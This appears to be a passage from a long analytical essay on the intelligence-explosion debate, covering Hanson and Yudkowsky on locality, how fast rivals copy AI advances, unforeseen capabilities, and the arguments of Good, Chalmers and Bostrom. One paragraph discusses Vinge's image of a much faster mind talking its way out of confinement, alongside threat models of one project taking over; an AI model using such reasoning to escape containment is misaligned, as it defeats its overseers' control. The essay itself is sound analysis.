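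OpenAI's October release showed breadth instead. The company gave an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. Most results took, on average, about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Most also came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, as Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. For mathematicians, such a model is rather like the insight in the example of the 100 problems, because it makes a whole range of problems easier at once. But the totals don't show whether a few powerful ideas lie behind many of the results or whether the model worked out each one separately.

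In mathematics, a computer can check a formal proof step by step, but AI researchers have to train a model to find out whether a new design works. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an improvement whose benefit grows with scale may look unimpressive in a small experiment, or even make a small model worse. An AI could therefore think of something as valuable as the Transformer and still need a very large training run to recognise its value. Improving data may be easier to automate. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whom Patel and Han cite, noted that many past improvements in data look like ones that automated researchers could find simply by training models on different selections of text and comparing the results.

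## Can one project keep an insight to itself?

A new insight as valuable as the Transformer would put its discoverers ahead only until other developers had it too. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed most about locality, the degree to which gains stay with the project that made them.

### Minds that cannot trade

In his November 2008 post *Total Nano Domination*, Yudkowsky expected AIs to have particular trouble trading improvements because AI projects had so little in common. He gave the full argument within a week, in *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*.

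He imagined two AIs that each see an apple for the first time. Each forms its own concept of the apple and builds further ideas on it. Even if both run the same source code, their thoughts are "effectively written in a different language". They could start building a shared vocabulary by looking at the same apple, but this would take a lot of work, and more if the AIs had different designs. Programmers in 2008 could download a database of chess games, but nobody sold a ready-made understanding of chess that would work in any program. It was easier to give each new program the raw games and let it learn for itself, and cheaper computing would make this easier still.

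Yudkowsky thought the same barrier applied to code. An AI that finds a faster way to search its own memory can't easily sell the change to an AI whose memory works differently. General algorithms are easier to transfer, but he noted that only a few had come into wide use. An AI that could understand a foreign algorithm and rebuild itself around it could already do AI theory, and he expected a fast takeoff to begin at about that point. He therefore expected each improvement, and the gains that followed from it, to stay inside one system.

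He said this would hold if AI projects at the time of takeoff were as incompatible with each other as those of 2008 were.

He also thought that free trade between AIs would not make people safe. Nobody can install an AI's improvements in a human brain, so people would be like a country that cannot adopt new technology while its neighbours advance. His warning about human survival therefore didn't depend on locality, although his prediction of a single dominant project did.

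### Smooth, steep or a cliff

In a comment on Hanson's post *Total Tech Wars*, Yudkowsky described three kinds of technology landscape, which differ in how much sharing can achieve.

- **Smooth:** No project can dominate the others, even if nobody shares anything.
- **Steep:** Without sharing, one project pulls ahead through compound growth. With sharing, the leader controls only a small part of all progress and cannot dominate.
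- **Cliff:** Progress is hard to share, or one more discovery is enough for a project to take over, even if everyone had shared everything until then. A project might also leave the sharing agreement and go on reading its rivals' open work while hiding its own.

Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology was probably steep and AI was a cliff.

Hanson's post warned that people can turn any new technology into a war by expecting their rivals to treat it as one. Yudkowsky replied that such expectations could decide the outcome only in a steep landscape. Hanson answered that Yudkowsky needed a very good argument that AI was far more winner-take-all than every earlier technology, and said he had not yet seen one.

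Hanson did describe one exception. A single group could become enormously rich if it made the last breakthrough needed for brain emulation when the necessary computers already cost far less than human workers. If the breakthrough came while computers were still expensive, emulations would replace workers gradually as prices fell. This exception resembles Yudkowsky's resource overhang, since in both cases cheap hardware is available before someone finds the idea needed to use it.

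### Dreams of self-sufficiency

Hanson's general answer was his 1999 essay *Dreams of Autarky*. He thought futurists kept imagining autarky, or self-sufficiency, in space colonies that produce everything they need, small devices that manufacture almost anything, and lone AI projects that take over the world. He suggested that people picture the future this way because their ancestors lived in small tribes that supplied most of their own needs.

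Modern innovators depend on one another far more. Hanson wrote that for a sudden local takeover, a small group would need a field where it could keep making advances at will without help from other fields, and where those advances were enough to overpower everyone else. He accepted that isolated groups were becoming more capable, but connected groups were also improving and remained far ahead.

Yudkowsky objected that computers were a counterexample. Sending information cost almost nothing, yet a typical computer did its hard calculations on its own chips rather than sending them to distant specialised machines. Hanson replied that each industry suited the conditions of its time, and that nobody knew which way those conditions would change.

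For AI, they changed in the direction Hanson favoured. Most people now use leading models through distant data centres full of specialised chips, which the model's developer usually buys or rents from other companies. Such a developer has customers, suppliers and former employees who all learn something about its work.

### How the barriers fell

Yudkowsky's condition no longer holds. Google published the Transformer in 2017 and its competitors adopted it, so when one developer finds a better way to train one, others can usually try the same change.

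His argument also concerned trade between AIs and left out the people who build them. Researchers read each other's papers and rewrite the methods in their own code, so ideas can spread between projects without the AIs having to understand one another. People also carry ideas with them when they change jobs. Anthropic's founders, for example, had worked at OpenAI.

Even learned content has proved easier to move than he expected, because language models all use ordinary text. In distillation, a developer collects one model's answers and trains another model on them. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model, and made 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to train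 a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, without needing to know how o1 worked inside.

In this process, the student learns its own concepts from examples rather than copying the teacher's internal ones, much as Yudkowsky's chess programs learned from a shared database of games. He was right that raw thoughts are hard to trade, but developers found an easy way to avoid the problem.

### Four months after o1

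OpenAI's first reasoning model is a good test because it introduced a large and visible change. On 12 September 2024 the company released o1-preview, which works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI hid most of this reasoning from users and did not publish its method for building the model.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a preview of its own reasoning model about ten weeks later. According to *Uncomfortably close*, an article on Chinese AI, Alibaba followed within a week, and Google came third, in December. DeepSeek released the full version, R1, on 20 January 2025. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) describes its performance as comparable to o1's. In *I spent two days testing DeepSeek R1* (2025), the journalist Timothy B. Lee judged it almost as good as o1 and much cheaper.

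OpenAI's public lead in reasoning models therefore lasted about 130 days. The company had presumably known for longer that the method worked, since it had to build o1 first. But once o1 was released, rivals knew the approach was worth pursuing, and several succeeded without knowing the details of OpenAI's method.

DeepSeek then made copying even easier by publishing its method and letting anyone download the model, R1. A researcher says in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* that almost all work in 2025 on training language models by reinforcement (rewarding successful attempts) might have drawn on R1 in some way.

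### How far behind are the free models?

R1 is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its parameters and run it. The time such models take to match the best closed ones is a rough measure of how long an advantage lasts. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the time between the first day a closed model on public sale had reached each open model's score and the day that open model became available.

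| Open-weight model | Developer | Year | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | 2026 | 175 |

The lag grows each day until a better open model appears. By 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Ergo, the best American open model, was 177.

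Other measurements give similar or longer delays. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. For cybersecurity skills, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag at six to seven months in October 2026. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a lag of four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The two cybersecurity studies used different tests and models, so comparing them doesn't show whether the gap is growing or shrinking.

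Some of these figures may understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests whose questions are public but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train a model on public questions, on purpose or by accident. In the AISI results, the open model GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on short exercises but nearly seven months behind on a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

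Even ten months is a short time for an advantage to last in most industries. But all these studies measure the delay from the day a closed model becomes available to customers, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

### Copying or catching up?

The US government attributes much of the progress of Chinese models to distillation. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (September 2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from American models through millions of requests. They wrote that the companies used resellers to get around geographic restrictions, and that distillation was the core of the companies' development strategy.

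China rejected the US claims. According to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026), Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning credited China's AI development to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", and the ministry told the US to stop making unfounded accusations. At talks in July, AsiaOne reports, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitments.

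The American case is weakest for R1. The agencies said DeepSeek had distilled twelve models to train R1 and an earlier model, V3. Most of these, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after R1's release in January 2025, so they could only have helped with later versions. The twelve also don't include o1, the model R1 had caught up with. Scientific American mentions reports that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of using their models' outputs, which DeepSeek has denied.

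The accusation fits the dates better for newer models. The agencies wrote that Moonshot had used a large amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. According to Raschka's figures, Fable 5 was released in early June 2026, and Moonshot had announced K3 by July. If the agencies are right, the copying took only weeks.

People still disagree about how much distillation contributed overall. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data.

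Both explanations count against locality. If the agencies are right, a developer gives away part of its advantage by selling access to its model. If the Chinese account is right, rivals can reach the same level largely on their own. A secretive project could stop distillation by refusing to sell access, but that would not stop independent discovery.

### What a copier lacks

AsiaOne reports that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced computing power, and the US tightened its limits on chip sales to China again in November. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that developers who relied too heavily on distillation would come to depend on other people's breakthroughs.

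Computing power is not the only constraint. Amazon presumably had easier access to advanced chips than Moonshot did, yet Amazon's open model was further behind. But a project that fully understands a rival's idea may still have too few chips to use it, especially if the idea helps most at large scale, as the Transformer did.

*My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could also gain a clear technical advantage by training their models directly on user feedback. An outsider can copy a model's answers but not the record of which answers users found useful.

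A developer can also refuse to release its strongest model. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to trusted organisations because it could find and exploit software flaws without human help. About five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that an open-weight model from Z.AI also had strong abilities of this kind. By then, Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Limited access gave them time but didn't stop the ability from spreading, and the delay was similar to that for models sold openly.

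Some secrets do last longer. In 1940, two years before Chicago Pile-1, Fermi and his colleague Leo Szilard found that sufficiently pure graphite absorbs few enough neutrons for a chain reaction. Fermi wanted to publish, but Szilard pressed for secrecy and the result stayed private. In Germany, Walther Bothe measured graphite early in 1941 and found that it absorbed too many neutrons, probably because his samples contained impurities. The German project relied instead on scarce heavy water and never achieved a self-sustaining reaction.

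It is hard to know how much the secret contributed. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, recognised the problem of impurities, but army officials apparently thought that pure enough graphite would cost too much. Germany may therefore have lacked the material more than the idea, as a developer without chips would today. The American physicists also had no customers, so nobody outside the project could test the pile and work out that graphite was the answer, whereas anyone could pay to use o1.

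### What is a three-month lead worth?

So far, rivals have usually caught up within months. Whether that is quick enough depends on how fast the leader is improving. If capability doubles every D months, a lead of L months is worth a factor of

gap = 2^(L/D).

Suppose a project keeps an insight to itself for three months while its rivals follow the same path three months behind.

| Capability doubles every | Gap from a three-month lead | Lead needed for a tenfold gap |
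|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2-fold | 40 months |
| 3.6 months | 1.8-fold | 12 months |
| 1 month | 8-fold | 3.3 months |
| 1 week | about 8,200-fold | 3.3 weeks |

If growth is fast, a project doesn't need to keep an insight secret for long to gain an advantage. A three-month delay before rivals copy it hardly matters today, but the same delay could be decisive in a takeoff.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) applies the same calculation to the length of task that AI systems can complete. It estimates that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months, and that the task length closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. Closed models can therefore handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. That lead is worth money, but it is nowhere near enough to overpower everyone else.

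Yudkowsky had imagined a gain of between a hundredfold and a millionfold before nanotechnology. For a three-month lead to produce a hundredfold gap, capability would have to double about every two weeks. A millionfold gap would require a doubling every four or five days, and Hanson's figure of more than twenty orders of magnitude would require a doubling in less than a day and a half.

Yudkowsky gave a more extreme example, in which emulated researchers think 10,000 times as fast as people and so do almost a year of thinking in fifty minutes. One state finds a way to make its researchers think 50% faster, fifty minutes before anyone else does. By the time the others catch up, its researchers have had roughly an extra half-year of thought, in which they might find more improvements of the same size. He wrote that a 50% improvement in a computer industry laboratory in 2008 was just another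 news story, because using it meant building a new factory.

The table keeps the copying delay fixed while growth speeds up, but faster AI would also help the copiers. If the doubling time fell from 3.6 months to one month and the copying delay fell in proportion, from three months to 25 days, the gap would still be 1.8-fold. Rewriting code and generating training examples could easily speed up this much, but buying chips and building data centres probably could not. Copiers would also have to work with weaker AI than the leader's.

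The leader could also keep its newest model entirely private. The measured lags don't reflect this option, since they come from companies that sell their best models or give partners access to them. It would lose sales, which help pay for its computing, and at today's pace it would have to keep its newest model private for about a year to gain a tenfold lead over rivals who had started level. If capability doubled every month, it would need just over three months, and it could keep selling its older models in the meantime.

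## Should we expect capabilities that nobody foresaw?

A project with a private lead might use it for something its rivals had never considered. Yudkowsky put such unforeseen abilities last on his 2008 list and called them "magic", in the sense that a gun is magic to a wolf.

Yudkowsky thought human history gave a mild version of the same effect. Turning lead into gold once seemed impossible, and physicists managed it in the twentieth century. The Victorians who failed to foresee nanotechnology had the same kind of brain as the people who later thought of it. Set out in steps, his argument runs roughly as follows:

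1. People have often failed to foresee what later generations could do, even though human brains stayed the same.
2. A difference between minds can produce a much larger gap, as between a wolf and a hunter.
3. An AI smarter than people would look for ways to improve itself, because greater ability helps with almost any goal.
4. It would search better than people can, so it would find routes that they cannot picture.
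5. People should therefore expect larger jumps in capability than the ones they can picture.

The first step relies on a biased sample, because people remember predictions that were too cautious and forget hopes that were never fulfilled. For example, alchemists wanted to find an elixir of life as well as a way to make gold, and nobody has found the elixir.

The last step doesn't follow from the fourth, since a route that nobody pictured may lead to only a small gain. The third step starts with an AI that is already smarter than people, so unforeseen capabilities might make a takeoff faster, but they can't explain how an AI reached that level. Forecasters can model a cascade or a cycle by estimating a number such as k, but they can't do the same with magic, because the term describes only the forecaster's ignorance, not a process that would produce the gains.

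### The story Vinge could not write

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge had made a related claim. Early in his career he tried to write about the first human with artificially enhanced intelligence. *Vingean uncertainty* quotes his recollection that the editor John Campbell rejected the story with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." To write convincingly about how such a character thinks, an author would have to be that smart. *Vinge's Law*, an entry on the reference website Arbital, includes Vinge's remark that Mark Twain could have predicted television but a dog never could.

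Vinge argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that existing models of the future will fail once minds greater than human ones drive progress. He wrote that science-fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future". He also distinguished faster minds from better ones by asking whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would ever reach a human insight.

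He still made predictions about the years before the wall. He expected superhuman intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030, and described what people would see if he was wrong. In that case, computer hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. The world would have some very powerful machines, but none would ever "wake up".

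### Knowing the destination but not the route

We can predict the result of a smarter mind's actions without being able to predict the actions themselves. In Yudkowsky's 2008 post *Belief in Intelligence*, a friend drives him to the airport through a city Yudkowsky doesn't know. He can confidently predict that they will arrive, even though he can't predict a single turn. He needs to know only that his friend wants to get him there, drives well and knows the city.

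*Vingean uncertainty* compares Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, with an imaginary program called RandomBlue, which picks its moves at random. Suppose an opponent sees that Deep Blue has 20 legal moves, has no idea which it will choose and gives each a 5% chance. The opponent would make the same forecast for RandomBlue in that position, but would expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. A strange move is probably a good one if Deep Blue made it, but probably a mistake if RandomBlue did.

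Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, argues that it is impossible to predict the steps a smarter system will take, though it may still be possible to predict the outcome. How predictable a system is also depends on the setting. In noughts and crosses, people already know the best moves, so no player can surprise them by doing better. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, notes that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but does know that it won't knock the board over.

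In these examples, people can predict success without knowing how it will happen, but they also know that success is possible. The passenger knows that the airport exists and that roads lead to it, and the chess player knows that the rules allow a win. If we knew that large improvements were possible, we could likewise predict that an AI would become more capable if it wanted to and was good at getting what it wanted. But that possibility is in dispute in the debate with Hanson. An AI might be an excellent designer and still find that no large improvement is available with the computers and time it has.

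### Do surprises favour the searcher?

Yudkowsky's later paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) gave a reason to expect surprises to be helpful on average. Unknown possibilities include bad investments as well as good ones, but a sensible investor wouldn't buy a contract that costs a penny and can lose a quadrillion dollars. An intelligent agent likewise looks for good surprises and avoids bad ones, so a wider range of unknown possibilities should raise its expected returns.

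A small calculation shows how this works. Suppose that each untested change to a factory is equally likely to have any effect on output between a 10% loss and a 10% gain. A manager who adopts one at random gains nothing on average. If the manager tests n changes and keeps the best, the average gain in per cent is

10 × (n − 1) / (n + 1).

Testing four changes gives an average gain of 6%, testing nine gives 8%, and testing 99 gives 9.8%. Choosing the best of several uncertain changes produces a gain, as Yudkowsky argued, but no amount of testing raises it above 10%. A better searcher gets closer to the best option, but how good that option is depends on the world. The calculation also leaves out the cost of testing, which can be very high for a new AI design.

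Discoveries can reveal limits too. Yudkowsky noted that modern physics contains restrictions unknown in the nineteenth century, such as the speed-of-light limit. He also gave a reason to doubt some kinds of magic, such as faster-than-light travel, which would make it harder to explain why nobody from another star has visited. The same reasoning counts against time travel into the past, since we don't see time travellers.

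Chaos theory, the study of systems in which tiny differences grow rapidly, implies limits on prediction that apply to every mind. AI Impacts uses the example of a pinball bouncing between round disks. Uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce. After 12 bounces it has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, so an uncertainty the size of an atom has become as large as the disks. Nobody can measure the ball's position more precisely than the size of an atom, so even a superintelligence couldn't predict the thirteenth bounce. AI Impacts concludes that the ceiling on such skills is low, though the statistics of the motion may still be predictable. Limits on prediction also don't always prevent control, because a player with flippers can correct the ball's path as it moves.

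Yudkowsky was uneasy about the argument. He wrote that it seemed impossible to defeat, which would make it "insensitive to reality". He did not know how anyone could find out in advance that there were no large unknown returns, if that were the case. He therefore put the argument at the end of his case for an intelligence explosion and said that the rest was supposed to stand without it. He also rejected the conclusion that a mind slightly smarter than a human would certainly take over the universe in five seconds.

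The argument is stronger when the question is whether people can contain an AI. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. He argued that the prisoners, given years of their own time, could surely devise "helpful advice" that would happen to set them free. A plan to confine such a mind fails if it overlooks a single way out. An intelligence explosion requires much more, because the surprises have to be large and each has to help produce others.

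### Hanson's rule

In a post called *Test Near, Apply Far*, published on 3 December 2008, Hanson argued that new theories and abstractions are so easy to invent that people should test them on familiar cases, where evidence is plentiful, before applying them to subjects like this one. Companies often asked him whether prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, could forecast the distant future. He said that they could, but that anyone with doubts should test them on many similar short-term forecasts. Likewise, he argued that a theory of how Einstein made his great leaps should also explain ordinary insights, because there are too few Einsteins to test it on.

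Yudkowsky replied by asking how Hanson would have handled the arrival of human intelligence using only abstractions that someone could have tested before humans appeared. He also asked whether the rule would have helped anyone foresee that year's financial crisis, which some investors had predicted well enough to make money.

Hanson answered that it was hard to say what evidence such hypothetical observers would have had, and he accepted that some of them might not have had enough to do a decent job of predicting. This concession matters because the arrival of humans is the closest precedent for the event they were debating. But it doesn't help Yudkowsky predict anything, because an observer with no tested theory of intelligence would have had no good reason either to expect humans or to rule them out.

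We can apply Hanson's test to part of the argument from magic. AI systems now surprise experts fairly often, so we can check whether the surprises are about how soon something happens or about what is possible at all. This difference mattered to Yudkowsky, who expected surprises like the one nanotechnology would have been to the Victorians, not merely the discovery that nanotechnology was 50% faster than people had thought.

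### Sudden abilities and sudden scores

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described what they called emergent abilities of language models, which small models lack and larger ones have. On some tasks, such as multi-digit arithmetic, models scored close to zero or no better than chance until they reached a certain size, then improved sharply. Extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted this.

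The following year, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of these jumps came from how the tasks were scored. Suppose a model must give a ten-digit answer and gets credit only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets credit with probability p¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
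|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

The values in the left-hand column can rise steadily while those in the right-hand column stay near zero and then rise sharply. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, several of the sudden jumps became smooth curves.

In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that on some tasks, even with smoother scoring, models stayed at chance until their general skill at predicting text passed a certain level. Scoring therefore explains many of the jumps, but apparently not all. The right-hand column is also still the relevant measure for a customer who needs the whole ten-digit answer. And a smooth curve helps a forecaster only if someone has thought of the task and chosen a suitable measure in advance.

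Progress on hard mathematics has been surprising mainly for its speed. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the most difficult set of problems in its FrontierMath test, in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. Fourteen months later, the technology outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%. A forecaster who expected this to take ten years would have been badly wrong about the date, but would have known exactly what ability to look for, because mathematicians had written the problems in advance.

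### A faster method and a proof that it cannot get much better

OpenAI's AI-generated work on matrix multiplication in autumn 2026 was a surprise about what is possible. A matrix is a table of numbers, and computers multiply matrices constantly. Multiplying two tables with n rows and n columns the ordinary way takes about n³ operations. The exponent of matrix multiplication, written ω, is the lowest power of n that any method can reach or come arbitrarily close to. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) gives the formal definition. The exponent can't be below 2, because the answer alone has n² entries.

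Maier (2026) traces the search for the exponent of matrix multiplication in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. Volker Strassen proved an upper bound of 2.81 in 1969, and decades of further work lowered it to about 2.371. Many researchers expected the true value to be 2. OpenAI then lowered the bound to below 2.258 in September 2026 and to 9/4, or 2.25, in October. On 24 November it released a proof that no method can do better. Zhou (2026) notes in *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* that the result holds over every field, meaning any number system where the usual rules of arithmetic, including division, apply.

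| Method | Exponent | n to that power, for n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3 | 1 trillion |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.81 | about 170 billion |
| Best before September 2026 | 2.371 | about 3 billion |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | 2.25 | 1 billion |
| Hoped for, now impossible | 2 | 100 million |

The last column leaves out constant factors, which can be large, and Maier doesn't expect the result to change practical computing.

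The faster method starts from polynomials, which are expressions such as 3x² + 5x + 2. A computer can multiply two polynomials with three coefficients each using five multiplications, rather than the nine needed to multiply every pair of coefficients. It evaluates both polynomials at five values of x, multiplies each pair of results and works out the answer from the five products. OpenAI's proof combines many of these faster polynomial multiplications and converts them into matrix multiplications.

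The proof of the limit works by contradiction. It uses networks, built from simple components, that check whether all the words in a list are different. If some method beat 9/4, a designer could use it to shrink these networks repeatedly, until they were smaller than a separate proof allows.

The same research programme produced a better method than experts had managed in decades and, within two months, ended the hope of reaching an exponent of 2. The limit applies to any mind that multiplies matrices, however intelligent, including an AI trying to improve its own software.

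People could also follow the work once they had seen it, even though mathematicians had looked for a faster method for more than fifty years and missed the route the AI found. On 22 October, less than three weeks after OpenAI released the 9/4 bound, Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026) published their own version of the proof in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*. They extended it from the complex numbers to every field and showed that its ingredients could not give a figure below 9/4, whereas a wolf that has seen a gun can't explain how it works, let alone find the limits of its design. Whether another approach could do better remained open until OpenAI's November proof showed that none could.

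## What does each argument for an intelligence explosion assume?

The 9/4 limit on matrix multiplication would count against an intelligence explosion only if the explosion required faster multiplication than the limit allows, and arguments for an explosion differ in what they assume it requires. Most rely on recursion, though their critics dispute different premises. Yudkowsky also gave two reasons to expect a sudden jump in capability that need not begin with self-improvement.

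### Good: a better designer

Good's 1965 paragraph contains a short argument:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine, which far surpasses anyone at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The ultraintelligent machine can therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines can design better ones still, and so on, until human intelligence is far behind.

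Good's argument relies only on recursion and does not need a cascade or a great insight. Either a single project or a whole industry could do the designing.

The fourth step doesn't follow from the third. A machine might design better machines than people can and still be unable to design one better than itself. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers repaired the first round of the argument. If the ultraintelligent machine is the best that people can design, then any machine better than people can design is also better than the ultraintelligent machine. This doesn't show how much better the new machine would be, or whether later machines would keep improving.

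In a 2012 reply to 26 commentaries on *The Singularity*, Chalmers tested the reasoning on a parody prompted by a teacher's remark. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a teacher better than any other could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" should follow. An obvious flaw is that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who teach 10% better. Chalmers thought AI design might differ from teaching here, but found the comparison worth thinking about.

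### Chalmers: proportional gains

Chalmers split the argument into three premises so that critics would have to say which one they rejected:

1. Within centuries, there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. Within decades of that, there will be AI more intelligent than any human.
3. Within decades of that, there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

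Each premise assumes that no disaster, lack of interest or deliberate ban gets in the way. To support the first, Chalmers argued that people will eventually be able to emulate a brain, and that if unguided evolution could produce human intelligence, people should be able to produce it too. The second requires a method that people can extend. Programmers can usually improve a program, but a more exact copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original, so emulation alone would not be enough.

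The third premise rests on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. He also gave a version that avoids the word "intelligence". Let G measure some ability, such as programming, and let G′(x) be the highest level of that ability that system x can give to a system it builds. People must be able to build something better at programming than themselves, so G′ must be greater than G for people. In addition,

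G′(a) / G′(b) ≥ G(a) / G(b)

must hold whenever a is a better programmer than b. In other words, a system with twice the programming ability must be able to build programs with at least twice the ability. If the first AI is δ times as good as its makers, each later generation is then at least δ times as good as the one before, and n generations multiply the ability by at least δⁿ.

If ability grows by 10% a generation, it increases a hundredfold in 49 generations, so the thesis has to hold only for a limited time. Chalmers considered diminishing returns the most serious objection of this kind, and gave the example of gains that fall from 10% to 5% to 2.5%. Gains that shrink more slowly than this also matter.

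| Each gain compared with the last, starting at 10% | Largest possible total gain | Generations to a hundredfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| The same | unlimited | 49 |
| 2% smaller | about 130-fold | 144 |
| 5% smaller | about 7-fold | never |
| Half as large | 21% | never |

The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of shrinking improvements can approach a limit. Chalmers answered that his argument stipulates a minimum gain in each generation, so a critic has to attack the proportionality thesis. He thought the success of his argument might largely depend on that thesis, and was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had concentrated on it.

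His evidence for the thesis was thin. He wrote that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average human is fairly small, while the difference in what they designed is very large, since Turing designed a computer and the average human designs nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, points out that this is a single example from the early days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that the example doesn't separate intelligence from design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries may well have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. Both criticisms seem right. They leave the thesis unsupported but don't show that it is false.

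Chalmers had a fallback argument based on speed. A being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years would be far more capable than people, even if its ideas were no better than theirs. This would preserve much of the conclusion, but it assumes faster minds rather than better ones, and fast minds may still have to wait for experiments.

Chalmers accepted that an intelligence explosion could make an AI vastly better at programming without making it much better at science or politics, though he expected enough abilities to rise together to make the result important. He thought the most likely obstacle to an explosion was motivation, since people or AI systems might decide not to build successors.

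Hanson complained that Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to be interesting. He argued that IQ scores were rising by three points a decade and cultures were developing, so intelligence would eventually reach any level without an explosion. Chalmers replied that three points a decade adds only 90 points in 300 years. But the exchange shows that Chalmers's argument implies little about how fast intelligence would grow or how concentrated the growth would be. His conclusion would hold even if the change were spread over decades and shared by many companies, and Hanson expected a faster change than that.

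### Bostrom: effort divided by difficulty

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* treats improvement as a continuous process:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the amount of design effort, adjusted for its quality. Recalcitrance is the effort that each further unit of intelligence requires. The argument has three premises:

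1. As an AI becomes more intelligent, it adds more design effort of its own.
2. Recalcitrance stays low or falls for a sustained period.
3. Nothing outside the process stops it first.

Thorstad describes a version in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. An equation that reproduces these figures is

dI/dt = c(1 + I) / R(I).

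Here I is the AI's intelligence, starting at 1, and R is recalcitrance. The 1 in the brackets is a constant human effort, which the AI's own effort equals at the start. R is 1/I, so recalcitrance halves whenever intelligence doubles. The constant c is ln 2 / 18 per month. With these values, people would double the AI's intelligence every 18 months without its help. Changing only how recalcitrance behaves gives very different results.

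| Recalcitrance when intelligence doubles | Time to double | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| Halves | 7.5 months | 18 months |
| Stays the same | 10.5 months | 13 years |
| Rises by 41% | 12.7 months | 129 years |
| Doubles | 15.4 months | about 2,100 years |

The first doubling takes about seven to fifteen months in every row, so early progress would be only weak evidence of which row describes the world.

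Bostrom gave several reasons to expect low recalcitrance. Programmers might need only one more clever idea, an insight in Yudkowsky's sense, to reach superintelligence. Developers might run an AI on more hardware, or let it read something like the whole Library of Congress. An AI's general reasoning might cross a threshold and become good enough for the AI to improve itself. If people emulated a brain, the first few improvements to the emulation might be easy. Thorstad finds most of these developments plausible but sees no reason to think they would be large and lasting enough for an explosion. He regards the single clever idea and the threshold in general reasoning as restatements of the hope for an explosion, offered without evidence that either is likely.

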